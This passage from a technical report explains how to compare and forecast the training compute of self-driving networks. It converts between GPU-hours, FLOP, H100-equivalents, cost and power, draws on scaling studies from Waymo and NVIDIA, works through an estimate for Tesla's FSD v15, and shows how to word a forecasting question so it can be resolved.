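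Several of these errors can occur together and cancel out. If the operation count covered only the forward pass and the utilisation guess were three times too low, the two estimates would still agree. Checking the multiply-adds, the factor of 3 and the number of samples is therefore useful even when the estimates match.

If no mistake turns up, the operation count is usually the better estimate for a network with a full published description, because it uses facts about the run instead of guesses about efficiency. Outsiders know neither the layers of a network like Tesla's nor the number of training examples, so they can use only the hardware method. A developer can use both methods, and publishing the count, the GPU-hours and the chip together would let anyone calculate the utilisation.

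## Choosing a common unit for comparing runs

If a developer publishes a run's operation count, GPU-hours and chip, readers can compare the run with others in almost any unit. The choice of unit matters because two runs that look equal in one unit can differ 40-fold in another.

| Unit | What equal figures mean | What it leaves out | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | Chips were occupied for the same time | Chip, number format, utilisation | Schedules, budgets, tests on identical chips |
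| FLOP, petaFLOP/s-days | The training needed the same amount of arithmetic | Precision, elapsed time, wasted hours | Comparing finished networks across years |
| H100-equivalent hours | The chips could have done the same arithmetic at peak | Utilisation, memory, networking | Adding up mixed fleets of chips |
| Benchmark time | Two systems train one standard network equally fast | Every other kind of network | Choosing a system |
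| Dollars | The runs cost the same | Price changes, who owns the chips | Who could afford the run |
| Megawatt-hours | The runs used the same electricity | How efficient the chips are | Electricity bills and emissions |
| Megawatts | The sites can draw the same power | What the power is for, and for how long | The size of a data centre |

Three training efforts from earlier sections need nearly the same number of operations. The next table assumes that Tesla trained its 48 networks in FP32 on V100s at 30% utilisation, that Yang and colleagues used 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, and that Valeo's planned run of its 9-billion-parameter world model would reach 25%. The energy figures use each chip's maximum power and the overheads explained under megawatts below.

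| | Tesla, 48 networks | Yang and colleagues, older design, first stage | Valeo, planned run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | V100 | A100 | H100 |
| GPU-hours | 70,000 | 4,134 | 1,600 |
| FLOP | 1.2 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| PetaFLOP/s-days | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| H100-equivalent hours, 16-bit peaks | 8,800 | 1,300 | 1,600 |
| H100-equivalent hours, each chip's lowest format | 4,400 | 650 | 1,600 |
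| Megawatt-hours | 41 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

Tesla's build is the smallest of the three in FLOP but by far the largest in every other unit. The H100-equivalent rows overstate it because they are calculated using the V100's tensor cores, which FP32 training does not use.

### GPU-hours on identical chips

GPU-hours are usually the best unit for a team that trains on one type of chip. Someone managing 64 H100s can see that a job needing 1,600 GPU-hours will fill the cluster for 25 hours. With only a FLOP figure, they would have to guess the utilisation first.

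GPU-hours also include wasted time, which a count of operations leaves out. For example, the debugging option described earlier made NVIDIA's robotics team use 2.5 times as many GPU-hours for the same number of operations. A developer choosing between two designs, as Yang and colleagues were, wants to know how long the GPUs wait for memory and video, because that time costs money.

The chips have to be identical, and sharing a name doesn't guarantee that. The fastest version of the V100 has a peak throughput 17% higher than the slowest.

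### PetaFLOP/s-days

Total FLOP is the better unit when runs use different chips. Large totals are easier to read in petaFLOP/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Reflection's language model, for example, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 38,000 petaFLOP/s-days.

An H100's dense 16-bit peak is almost exactly one petaFLOP/s, so at peak it would take about a day to do one petaFLOP/s-day of computation. At 25% utilisation, it would take about four days, or 97 GPU-hours.

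People sometimes multiply a cluster's peak throughput by the days it ran and report the result in petaFLOP/s-days. For Tesla's 2021 cluster, that would give 1,800 petaFLOP/s-days for each day it ran, but at 25% utilisation the cluster would perform only 450.

### H100-equivalents

The number of H100-equivalents in a set of chips is the number of chips times the peak rate of each, divided by the peak rate of an H100. This measures the set's speed. Multiplying it by hours of use gives H100-equivalent hours, which can describe a run.

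The conversion requires choosing a number format, which can change the result a lot. This table converts one chip of each type to the common unit, using dense peak rates.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | Each chip's lowest floating-point format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 (16-bit) |
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 (FP8) |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.5 (FP4) |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 17.7 (FP4) |

The A100 has no floating-point format shorter than 16 bits, so the last column compares its 16-bit rate of 312 teraFLOP/s with the H100's FP8 rate of 1,979. The A100's value is therefore half what it is in the 16-bit comparison, while Rubin's is more than four times as high. A fleet of 1,000 A100s and 1,000 Rubins would come to about 4,400 H100-equivalents in 16-bit arithmetic and 17,800 in the lowest-precision formats.

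Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses 8-bit rates to estimate that the world's AI chips are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. The A100 is worth 0.32 H100s at either 8-bit or 16-bit rates, because it can multiply 8-bit integers at twice its 16-bit rate. The B200's value is also the same at both rates. Rubin's value is higher at 8-bit, and a driving team that trains in BF16 would get less than half the compute that Rubin's 8-bit figure suggests.

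A chip's lowest-precision format may not be usable for training. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI designed to run finished models, does 3.4 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and 13.4 in 4-bit. It is worth 1.7 H100s if you compare 8-bit rates, and 6.8 if you compare its 4-bit rate with the H100's 8-bit rate. But the article warns that the 4-bit format may not be good enough for training, so the higher figure is of little use for estimating training compute.

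Tesla's 81,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 are also ambiguous, because the conversion depends on which number format is used to compare chips. If the whole cluster were B200s, the figure would mean about 36,000 chips based on 16-bit rates, or 18,000 based on the rate for each chip's lowest-precision format.

H100-equivalents are still much better than a chip count when a fleet is changing. An entry in Epoch AI's *Publications* from November 2026 estimates that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more TPUs than in the previous quarter, but that their combined computing speed doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer TPUs were faster.

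### Time on a benchmark

A peak rate is a chip's theoretical maximum speed, while a benchmark measures the performance of a complete system, including its memory, networking and software. In MLPerf Training, a widely used set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, everyone trains the same network on the same data until it reaches a set quality, and the score is the elapsed time. Multiplying that time by the number of chips gives chip-hours. If one system needs 100 chip-hours and another needs 40, each chip in the second system does the work of 2.5 chips in the first on that network.

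The ratio can be quite different for another network. MLPerf also tests how fast hardware runs trained networks, and NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page of results in Chinese, includes eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers. The B300 server was 20% faster on the language model DeepSeek R1. On Qwen3-VL, which also takes in images, the B300 server produced 78 tokens a second and the B200 server 79. The two Qwen3-VL results came from different companies using different software, which may explain why the newer chip had no advantage.

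Old results also go out of date as software improves. The NVIDIA software improvements mentioned earlier cut the time for the GPT-3 benchmark by 37% during 2024 on the same chips.

A driving developer with access to two chips can avoid most of this by training its own network on both for an hour. The ratio of examples processed per second gives a conversion factor for that network, including the effect of the developer's own video pipeline. Outsiders can rarely do this, and a standard language-model benchmark is a doubtful substitute when the network takes input from seven cameras.

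### Dollars

Dollars are the only unit here that can cover chips, electricity and engineers together. They also show who could afford to repeat a run, although a GPU-hour doesn't have a single price.

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) count the value that hardware loses during a training run as a cost of the run, and assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value in the first year. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H100 at $26,000, so an H100 would lose about 96 cents of value per hour. In the runs that Cottier and colleagues studied, chips made up 44% of the cost on average, and servers, networking and electricity made up the rest. If the same split applied here, an H100-hour would cost about $2.20 and Valeo's planned run about $3,500.

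Renting can cost much more. Heffernan reports in *SpaceX* that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 GPUs, mostly H100s, at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. That is up to $7.80 per GPU-hour, and at that rate Valeo's run would cost about $12,000. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the final training run used up only $40 million in hardware value and electricity.

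Comparing runs in dollars across years mixes changes in the amount of computing with changes in its price. Epoch AI found that peak performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, so the same budget bought more than twice as much after two years. Comparisons between companies can also be skewed, because Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, but NVIDIA's at what customers pay, which includes NVIDIA's large profit margin.

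A cost in dollars also depends on what is counted. Cottier and colleagues estimate that staff, including their equity, made up 29% to 49% of the development costs of four large language models. They also assume that total compute, including experiments and failed attempts, was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. A developer of driving networks would have to add the cost of test cars and data collection.

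### Energy and megawatts

Megawatts measure power, which is a rate like FLOP/s, and megawatt-hours measure energy, which is an amount like FLOP. Megawatt-hours can therefore describe a training run, while megawatts can only describe the site where it happened.

Energy made up only 2% to 6% of the development costs of the four language models. Power capacity matters more than energy costs, because a company can't run chips that its site has no electricity for.

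Power figures also understate growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, while its compute grew about fourfold a year.

#### Turning Tesla's 400 megawatts into chips

A formula from Epoch AI can convert the 400 megawatts that Tesla plans for the end of 2026 into a number of chips. It multiplies the H100's maximum draw of 700 watts by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, because NVIDIA's eight-GPU H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and its GPUs account for only 5.6 kilowatts of that. It then multiplies by 1.08, a value taken from Google's data centres, to include cooling and other losses in the building. The total is 1,376 watts per chip.

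400,000,000 ÷ (700 × 1.82 × 1.08) ≈ 290,000 H100s

Getting 290,000 requires several assumptions:

- The 400 megawatts cover the whole site. If they cover only the computing equipment, the answer is 314,000, and if they cover only the chips, it is 571,000. SpaceX, for example, reports "nameplate compute draw", which Heffernan explains as the number of GPUs multiplied by their power draw.
- All the servers are for training. Separate machines for storing and decoding video would leave less power for GPUs.
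- Every chip draws its maximum at the same moment. A company that expects lower use can install more chips on the same supply.
- Tesla's buildings are as efficient as Google's, which may be difficult in a Texas summer.
- Tesla meets its target.
- Every chip is an H100.

Tesla is very unlikely to fill new capacity with a chip from 2022. A B200 draws up to about 1,000 watts, so with the same overheads 400 megawatts would supply about 203,000 of them. Those would match 460,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 925,000 if you compare each chip at its lowest-precision format.

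The formula seems sound for older chips. Colossus 1, which mostly uses H100s, has more than 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts, or roughly 1,360 watts per GPU. The newer data centre nearby uses Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts it at 1.1 million H100-equivalents with 946 megawatts for computing equipment, or about 850 watts per H100-equivalent.

Tesla's own figures are closer to those of the newer site. Tesla gave 205 megawatts for its two clusters, and Converge Digest also lists 230,000 H100-equivalents for them, which works out to about 890 watts per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, 400 megawatts would power about 450,000 H100-equivalents. The ratio is rough because the two disclosures are from different quarters and state only minimums, but 450,000 still seems a better guess than 290,000.

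Some sites need much more power per H100-equivalent than that. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power, or about 1,570 watts per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, Tesla's 400 megawatts would supply only about 255,000 H100-equivalents.

### The case against FLOP

Most of these conversions use FLOP and FLOP/s, which critics argue are becoming a poor standard. One criticism is that peak FLOP/s doesn't reflect memory or the connections between chips, which often determine a system's actual speed.

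Epoch AI, which has relied on FLOP for years, published some of the strongest evidence for this in November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for inference, the use of a finished model. The index estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. Li applied it to the chips sold so far in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for this kind of work had grown 4.6 times in a year, while peak 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on the result, gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026 and the 90% range as 4.2 to 5.1.

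Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that by this index a GB300 is worth about 25 H100s, though its peak 8-bit rate is only 2.5 times as high. The gap comes from the workload. Each request keeps about 262,000 tokens of earlier material in the chips' memory and adds around 1,000 new ones, so the chips can run out of memory long before they reach their arithmetic limit. The Russian article rates the GB300 at eight H200s, which implies that an H200 is worth about three H100s.

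An H200 counts as exactly one H100-equivalent. IFP, an American think tank, explains that both chips contain the same piece of silicon for arithmetic but differ in their memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 gigabytes for the H200, and its *Chip Specifications* lists 80 for the H100. If a model's parameters take up 60 gigabytes on each chip, the H100 has 20 gigabytes left for requests and the H200 has 81, about four times as much.

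Networking also affects capacity per GPU. According to Nexithon Technologies, Blackwell GPUs of the same generation each have 1.9 times the capacity when NVIDIA connects 72 of them in one fast group instead of eight.

However, the index is calculated rather than measured. When Epoch AI tested it with the language model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. The workload is also very different from ordinary training, in which a chip typically uses each parameter it fetches on thousands of tokens and so spends more of its time on arithmetic. For training a driving network, chips would probably rank closer to their order by peak FLOP/s. The index may be more relevant when a large world model generates scenes for training, since generating them is inference.

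The criticism about memory and networking applies less to operations counted from the neural network, because that count doesn't depend on the chip. Valeo's planned run needs 1.438 × 10^21 FLOP on H100s, H200s or GB300s, and a chip with better memory would only finish sooner. Epoch AI's finding is a strong argument against using FLOP/s or H100-equivalents to measure what a fleet can do, but a much weaker one against using FLOP to describe a finished run.

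#### Precision

The reply doesn't address the objection that operations differ. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for precision in its database of training compute, and for some older models it even records integer operations in the same column as floating-point ones.

One alternative is to multiply each operation by its number of bits, as Epoch AI does in its study of chip prices and as US export rules do. Tesla's build took slightly fewer operations than Valeo's planned run, but if Tesla used FP32, its bit-weighted total is larger, at 3.8 × 10^22 compared with 2.3 × 10^22 for Valeo's run in BF16.

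The unweighted count seems fairer for comparing finished networks. Weighting by bits counts a 32-bit multiplication as two 16-bit ones, but a network trained in BF16 usually turns out about as good as one trained in FP32, so the extra bits improve the result very little. This is less clear for FP4, where rounding can harm training, so a FLOP total that includes a lot of FP4 arithmetic should at least come with a note of the format.

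Some operations also take more of a chip's time per FLOP because the chip has to wait for memory. Two networks with equal FLOP can therefore need very different numbers of GPU-hours on the same chip.

#### Equal FLOP and equal driving

Even a perfect count of compute would not show how well a network drives. Yang and colleagues got slightly better predictions from less training by compressing the images, but no measure of compute reflects the improvement in predictions.

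Epoch AI has the same difficulty with language models. When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It advises basing these estimates on models with similar algorithmic efficiency, because scores are harder to predict from compute when models differ in design, data and training methods.

A team that used about 10^21 operations today, roughly as many as Tesla may have used in 2019, would probably get a much better driving network than Tesla had then. It could start from a model that someone else had already trained, use a newer design and choose from far more recorded driving.

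## Forecasting the GPU-hours of a future driving network

A forecast of GPU-hours should start with training compute, which doesn't depend on the chip. The steps are:

1. Estimate the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, images or clips, and count the operations.
2. Choose the chip and number format the developer will probably use, and look up the dense peak rate.
3. Estimate the utilisation.
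4. Divide the compute by what one chip does in an hour:

GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (3,600 × peak rate × utilisation)

In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 does about 1.43 × 10^18 operations an hour at 40% utilisation and 8.9 × 10^17 at 25%.

Extrapolating from published GPU-hours can get the direction of change in training computation wrong. If Tesla's 70,000 hours were V100-hours with FP16 on the tensor cores, they amounted to about 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP. H100s at 40% utilisation would do the same work in about 6,600 GPU-hours. A developer could therefore do ten times as much computation as Tesla and report 66,000 GPU-hours, which would look like a slight fall in training effort.

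The first step, estimating the size of the network and its dataset, is the hardest because developers rarely announce either in advance. Scaling studies help by showing how much data and compute a network of a given size can use effectively.

### Waymo's 84 models

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that describes how a network's error falls as its parameters, data or compute increase. Besnier and colleagues used one to forecast the loss of Valeo's largest world model to within 3.6%. Baniodeh and colleagues did the most thorough study for motion forecasting, training 84 models with 0.9 to 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers.

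They set seven compute budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest. Within a budget, a larger model has to train on fewer examples. A model that is too small can't learn everything in the data, and one that is too large doesn't see enough of it, so the error plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve. The bottom of the curve is the best size for that budget. Across the seven budgets, with C as the training compute, the team found:

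best number of parameters ∝ C^0.63

best number of examples ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model 4.3 times as large on 2.8 times as many examples. Forecasters often need the reverse calculation, because a network's size tends to become public before its training compute does. A model ten times as large needs about 39 times the compute, since 10^(1/0.63) is 39. The exponent of 0.63 has an error margin of 0.08, which gives a range of 26 to 66 times. Assuming that the amount of data stays the same would give a forecast of only ten times the compute.

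The best motion models are about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same compute, so using a rule of thumb from language models would give far too many parameters and too little data.

The team also tested whether a lower error meant better driving. They briefly trained each model further to drive the car along a route, then ran it through 30-second simulated scenarios. A model failed a scenario if it caused a collision, or if it travelled much farther or much less far than the human driver had. The number of failures fell steadily as training compute rose. This gives developers a reason to keep increasing compute, although the team cautions that its experiments cover too narrow a range of compute to establish a law for driving quality.

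The error may also have a lower limit. It fell more slowly at the largest budgets, and a curve that levels off at a minimum fitted the results better than one that keeps falling. The minimum might reflect how unpredictable traffic is. It might also come from this dataset, whose examples overlap heavily because a new one starts every 1.5 seconds of driving.

#### The largest model in GPU-hours

An appendix to the Waymo study has the formulas for counting one pass of the 118-million-parameter model over all 541 million examples. Each example has 673 tokens that describe the scene and 176 that describe how eight road users move. The model's encoder holds three sevenths of the parameters and processes the scene tokens, while its decoder holds the rest and processes the motion tokens. With six operations per parameter per token, the count is:

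encoder: 6 × 50.6 million × 673 = 2.0 × 10^11 operations per example

decoder: 6 × 67.4 million × 176 = 0.7 × 10^11 operations per example

The sum is 2.75 × 10^11 operations per example, or 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP for the whole dataset.

The full formulas give a slightly higher total. Each decoder layer also has to process the scene tokens before using them, which raises the total to 1.6 × 10^20. Adding the attention products brings it to about 1.9 × 10^20, if the encoder and decoder each have 16 layers with a width of 512. Those dimensions are a guess, but they fit the parameter count and the proportions the team describes. Multiplying all 118 million parameters by all 849 tokens would give 3.3 × 10^20, which is too high because no token goes through the whole model.

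At 40% utilisation, 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP takes about 140 H100-hours. Small networks often have lower utilisation, and at 10% the same training would take about 550 H100-hours. Even this pessimistic estimate, for a motion network trained on 447,000 hours of driving, is less than 1% of Tesla's 70,000 GPU-hours.

### Networks that take in images

NVIDIA's study of camera networks is less encouraging about scale. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, doubling the amount each time. Their main network predicted the car's path for the next three seconds from a single front-camera image, the car's motion and an instruction such as "turn".

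More data kept improving the predictions, but by less and less. The fitted curve implies that, starting from 8,192 hours of driving data, cutting the error in the car's final predicted position by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours. A 3% cut would take 29,000 more hours, and a 5% cut 273,000.

Even those forecasts may be too optimistic. When the team fitted the curve to runs with up to 2,048 hours of data, it predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192 hours, or 1.7 times as much data.

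The network's size was part of the problem. A larger network, with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million, matched the smaller one's best result using only about 3,000 hours of driving. This fits Waymo's finding that developers should increase network size and data together.

#### How much compute the NVIDIA runs took

Training the smaller network on all 8,192 hours took about 24 hours on eight A100s, or 192 GPU-hours. The team trained in FP32 because 16-bit formats made the training unstable. At 30% utilisation, the run took 4 × 10^18 FLOP if the A100s used their CUDA cores, or 3.2 × 10^19 if they used TF32.

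A rough operation count favours the higher figure. The network's image encoder, ResNet-18, needs about 3.6 billion operations for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so it needs about 14 billion for NVIDIA's 734 by 270 images. The cameras recorded ten images a second, and the largest run went through its data twice. If the team used every image, training took 590 million forward passes and about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP in total. Eight A100s couldn't do that in a day on their CUDA cores even at full speed, but in TF32 they would need only 23% utilisation.

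A forecast also can't assume that compute grows in proportion to data. In this study, the team made 20 passes over the smallest dataset and two over the largest, so 512 times as much data took only 51 times as much compute. If NVIDIA collected the 273,000 extra hours of driving and again made two passes, training would take about 6,600 A100-hours, a modest amount. The cost of recording that much driving would probably limit the team long before the cost of the GPUs did.

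#### Does more data mean better driving?

NVIDIA also tested its networks in a simulator, on two highway scenarios with little traffic, and measured how far they drove before leaving the road. The distance stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at about one kilometre, even though the networks' predictions kept improving up to 8,192 hours.

This result seems to contradict Waymo's, perhaps because the tests were quite different. Waymo's models received a clean description of the scene, while NVIDIA's had to interpret simulated images after training on real ones. NVIDIA's team tried to narrow the gap between real and simulated images by altering the training images, but this didn't work. They think another cause of the result is that a network trained only to copy good driving never learns to recover from its own small mistakes.

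Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, found a result between the two. Their copying model drove better with more data, but the gains levelled off at about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or only 50 hours of driving. They also trained a model by reinforcement learning in a simulator, on at most 10,000 scenes. This model had far fewer collisions than the copying model and covered 99% of the distance to its goals.

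A developer that reaches such a plateau may well move its compute to reinforcement learning. Hours of recorded driving would then be a poor guide to training compute, because simulators can generate new experience for as long as the chips run.

Perception networks show diminishing returns too. In *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), another Waymo team trained networks with 25 to 483 million parameters to find objects in lidar, radar and camera data, using up to 51 million examples. Larger networks and more data always helped, but neither produced the steady gains typical of language models. The team suggests this is because another network had made most of the labels, much driving looks alike, and the team enlarged only one part of the design. The study used more than 10^22 FLOP in total, or about 11,000 H100-hours at 25% utilisation.

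What a network has to predict also affects how much compute is worth spending on it. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and 70 million frames of driving. They argue that the car's path, which is only a handful of numbers, provides too little information to train such large models well. When the models also had to predict images, their performance improved more as the dataset grew. If other developers add image prediction, their networks will have more to learn from each hour of driving and will probably need more compute to train on it.

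### A worked forecast for FSD v15

In November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15 of its driving software, FSD. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026), which reports comments by Elon Musk, says that a 3-billion-parameter model generates the driving actions. Tesla hasn't disclosed the number of training tokens. If we assume 10^12, the transformer shortcut gives 6 × 3 × 10^9 × 10^12, or 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. If we assume 10^13, it gives 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

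| Assumed tokens | Training compute, FLOP | H100-hours at 40% | H100-hours at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^22 | 13,000 | 20,000 |
| 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 130,000 | 200,000 |

Tesla's old figure of 70,000 GPU-hours falls inside this range, although it covered 48 networks and the new estimate is for only one. However, the estimated compute is between 2 and 150 times what Tesla used in 2019, depending on the token count and on how Tesla used its older chips.

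#### Are the token counts reasonable?

One check is to convert tokens into hours of driving. Tesla's vision encoder, which turns camera images into a form the other networks can use, produces 18 frames a second. If we also assume 1,000 tokens per frame, an hour of driving is about 65 million tokens, so 10^12 tokens is about 15,000 hours and 10^13 is about 154,000. Waymo used 169,000 hours for its perception study and 447,000 for motion forecasting, so Tesla, with millions of cars, could easily have trained on more than 10^13 tokens.

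Waymo's exponents provide another check. One pass over Waymo's dataset is 4.6 × 10^11 tokens. If that was about the right amount for the 118-million-parameter model, then by Waymo's formulas a 3-billion-parameter model, which is 25 times as large, should have about 10 times as much data, or 4 × 10^12 tokens. The result falls between the two assumed values, but this is a long extrapolation from motion data to camera data, and a token from a camera image probably carries less information than one of Waymo's.

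#### How uncertain is the forecast?

A central estimate might assume 3 × 10^12 tokens and 25% utilisation, which gives about 60,000 H100-hours. The token count could plausibly be higher or lower by a factor of three, and the utilisation by a factor of two. Combining these factors through the squares of their logarithms, as for the 2019 figure, gives an overall factor of about 3.7 either way, or a range of roughly 16,000 to 220,000 H100-hours.

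That range covers only one training run of one network. According to Tesla's release notes, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the vision encoder was trained on millions of internet videos and is also used in Tesla's robotaxis and humanoid robots. Anyone forecasting the GPU-hours for "FSD v15" therefore has to decide whether to count all, part or none of the encoder's training. A separate model of about 1 billion parameters draws the view of the road on the car's screen. If it was trained on as many tokens as the driving model, it would add a third to the compute.

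Tesla also has a much larger world model for producing synthetic training data, as Musk said in posts quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla's Unsupervised FSD future likely to bring Starlink to every model*. Training that model and generating video with it could take more compute than training the driving model.

The size of version 15 can also be used to estimate how fast Tesla's training compute may be growing. According to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*, Musk has said that version 15 has roughly ten times as many parameters as the version it replaces. If Tesla used the same amount of training data for both, the compute would have risen about tenfold. If it also increased the data in the proportion that Waymo found best, the compute would have risen about 39-fold.

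### Limits set by the car and the cluster

Another tenfold increase in parameters would be difficult in the cars Tesla sells now. Three billion parameters take up 3 gigabytes at 8 bits each, and 30 billion would take up 30. Musk said that AI4.5, a small upgrade to Tesla's current AI4 car computer, will have 24 gigabytes of memory instead of the planned 32.

The speed of the memory probably matters more than its size. A car's computer has to read the network's parameters from memory each time it calculates a new action. If it does this 18 times a second, it has to read 54 gigabytes a second for a 3-gigabyte network and 540 gigabytes a second for a 30-gigabyte one. Musk said limited memory bandwidth would make even 32 gigabytes hard to use.

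Older cars have a lower limit on network size. In Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026), Musk puts the effective memory bandwidth of the previous computer, AI3, at about an eighth of AI4's. If bandwidth is the only limit and everything else stays the same, AI3 could run a network of about 375 million parameters.

Because Musk expects cars to stay on AI4 for now, a forecast for Tesla's next version should probably assume a network at most a few times its present size. Training compute can still grow faster than network size. Tesla could train a network of the same size on ten times as many tokens, which would take ten times the GPU-hours, or it could train a larger "teacher" network in the data centre and then train the car's network to imitate it.

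The size of a developer's cluster sets an upper bound on GPU-hours, but for a large company the bound is too loose to help much. Tesla listed more than 230,000 H100-equivalents in its two Texas clusters, some of them not yet running. At full capacity, they could supply the table's highest estimate, 200,000 H100-hours, in under an hour, and about 500 million H100-hours in 90 days. Tesla plans to add more megawatts of training capacity, which would raise the bound even further above the estimate.

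The bound can rule out some forecasts for small teams. Valeo's server with four H100s can supply 8,640 GPU-hours in 90 days, or about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so a team using that server alone could not train a driving model with 10^23 FLOP in that time.

### How fast compute grows

When little is known about a future network, a forecaster can start from the general growth in training compute. Epoch AI measured this growth for the largest AI models since 2018 and broke it down by cause.

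| Cause | Median growth per year |
|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× |
| Number of chips | 1.69× |
| Training time | 1.53× |
| Total training compute | 4.17× |

The growth rates of the three causes multiply to about 3.6 rather than 4.17 because Epoch AI doesn't have all three values for every model. Utilisation may also have contributed slightly, growing 1.1 times a year, but only 22 models had the data needed to estimate this.

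Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the training time, so they grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year, while compute grew by a factor of more than 4. Applying the compute trend to GPU-hours would overestimate them by a factor of 1.6 after one year and 2.6 after two.

The difference is larger when a developer moves to a much faster chip. If Tesla's training compute grows at Epoch AI's rate, it will increase by a factor of 17 in two years. If Tesla also switches from H100s to Rubin chips in BF16, GPU-hours would rise by a factor of 4.3, because each Rubin does about four times as much computation per hour as an H100 at the same utilisation. The lower estimate for FSD v15 would go from 13,000 H100-hours to about 54,000 Rubin-hours.

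The trend might not last. Epoch AI also argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects training runs for the largest language models to reach that length around 2027. After that, developers could increase compute only by using more or faster chips. At the growth rates in the table, compute would then grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year, unless developers began adding chips faster.

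Driving networks are probably far from that limit. On 2,000 H100s, the 130,000-hour estimate for FSD v15 would take less than three days, so Tesla could make its runs many times longer. But developers of driving networks may have less reason to do so, given the diminishing returns in the studies above. Epoch AI's rate comes from companies competing to build the largest models, so for a driving network it is better used as a starting point than as a forecast.

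### Writing a question that can be resolved

Forecasting platforms ask people to put probabilities on future events and score them once the answer is known. A badly worded question may never get an answer, or may get one that has little to do with what the forecasters were thinking about. Take this draft:

> How many GPU-hours will Tesla need to train FSD v16?

Two people with the same expectations about Tesla could give answers that differ tenfold, because one counts H100 hours and the other Rubin hours, or because one includes the vision encoder and the other doesn't. The draft also doesn't specify a source for resolving the question. If the person resolving it used Tesla's recruiting page, the answer would probably be 70,000, a figure that was seven years old when version 15 came out.

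Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) is a forecasting question about the largest AI experiment by several dates. Its unit measures the amount of arithmetic, so forecasters didn't have to guess which chip the developer would use. For one of the dates, Metaculus gives the result as 321,000 petaFLOPS-days, which is 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that is 20 million H100-hours or 62 million A100-hours.

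Even with this unit, an "experiment" could mean one training run or a whole project, and someone still has to estimate the compute if the developer doesn't publish it.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which covers models trained with at least 10^27 FLOP, is a good template for the rest of the wording. The developer's own statement takes precedence. If there is none, the organisers use Epoch AI's estimate, or consult experts if Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates. The question becomes void if someone turns out to have trained such a model before it opened.

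A forecasting question that relies on a single source can become impossible to resolve, even when forecasters are confident of the answer. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) depended on a government finding that a model had used at least 10^26 FLOP. Forecasters put the chance at 90%, but Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, probably because President Trump revoked the executive order that had required companies to report such models that day. The question could still have been resolved if it had allowed independent estimates as a fallback.

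The draft about Tesla could become answerable with wording like this:

| Part of the question | Wording |
|---|---|
| Chip | Answer in H100-hours. Convert hours on other chips in proportion to their peak rates. |
| Number format | Use dense BF16 peak rates, whatever format Tesla trains in. |
| Scope | Count the final training run, including any reinforcement learning, of the network that outputs driving actions in the first customer release of FSD v16. Exclude the vision encoder if Tesla trains it separately, world models, labelling and failed runs. |
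| Source | Use a public statement by Tesla or one of its executives that refers to v16 by name. |
| Fallback | Otherwise, take Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for the same scope and divide it by 1.43 × 10^18. If there is no estimate by the end of 2028, annul the question. |

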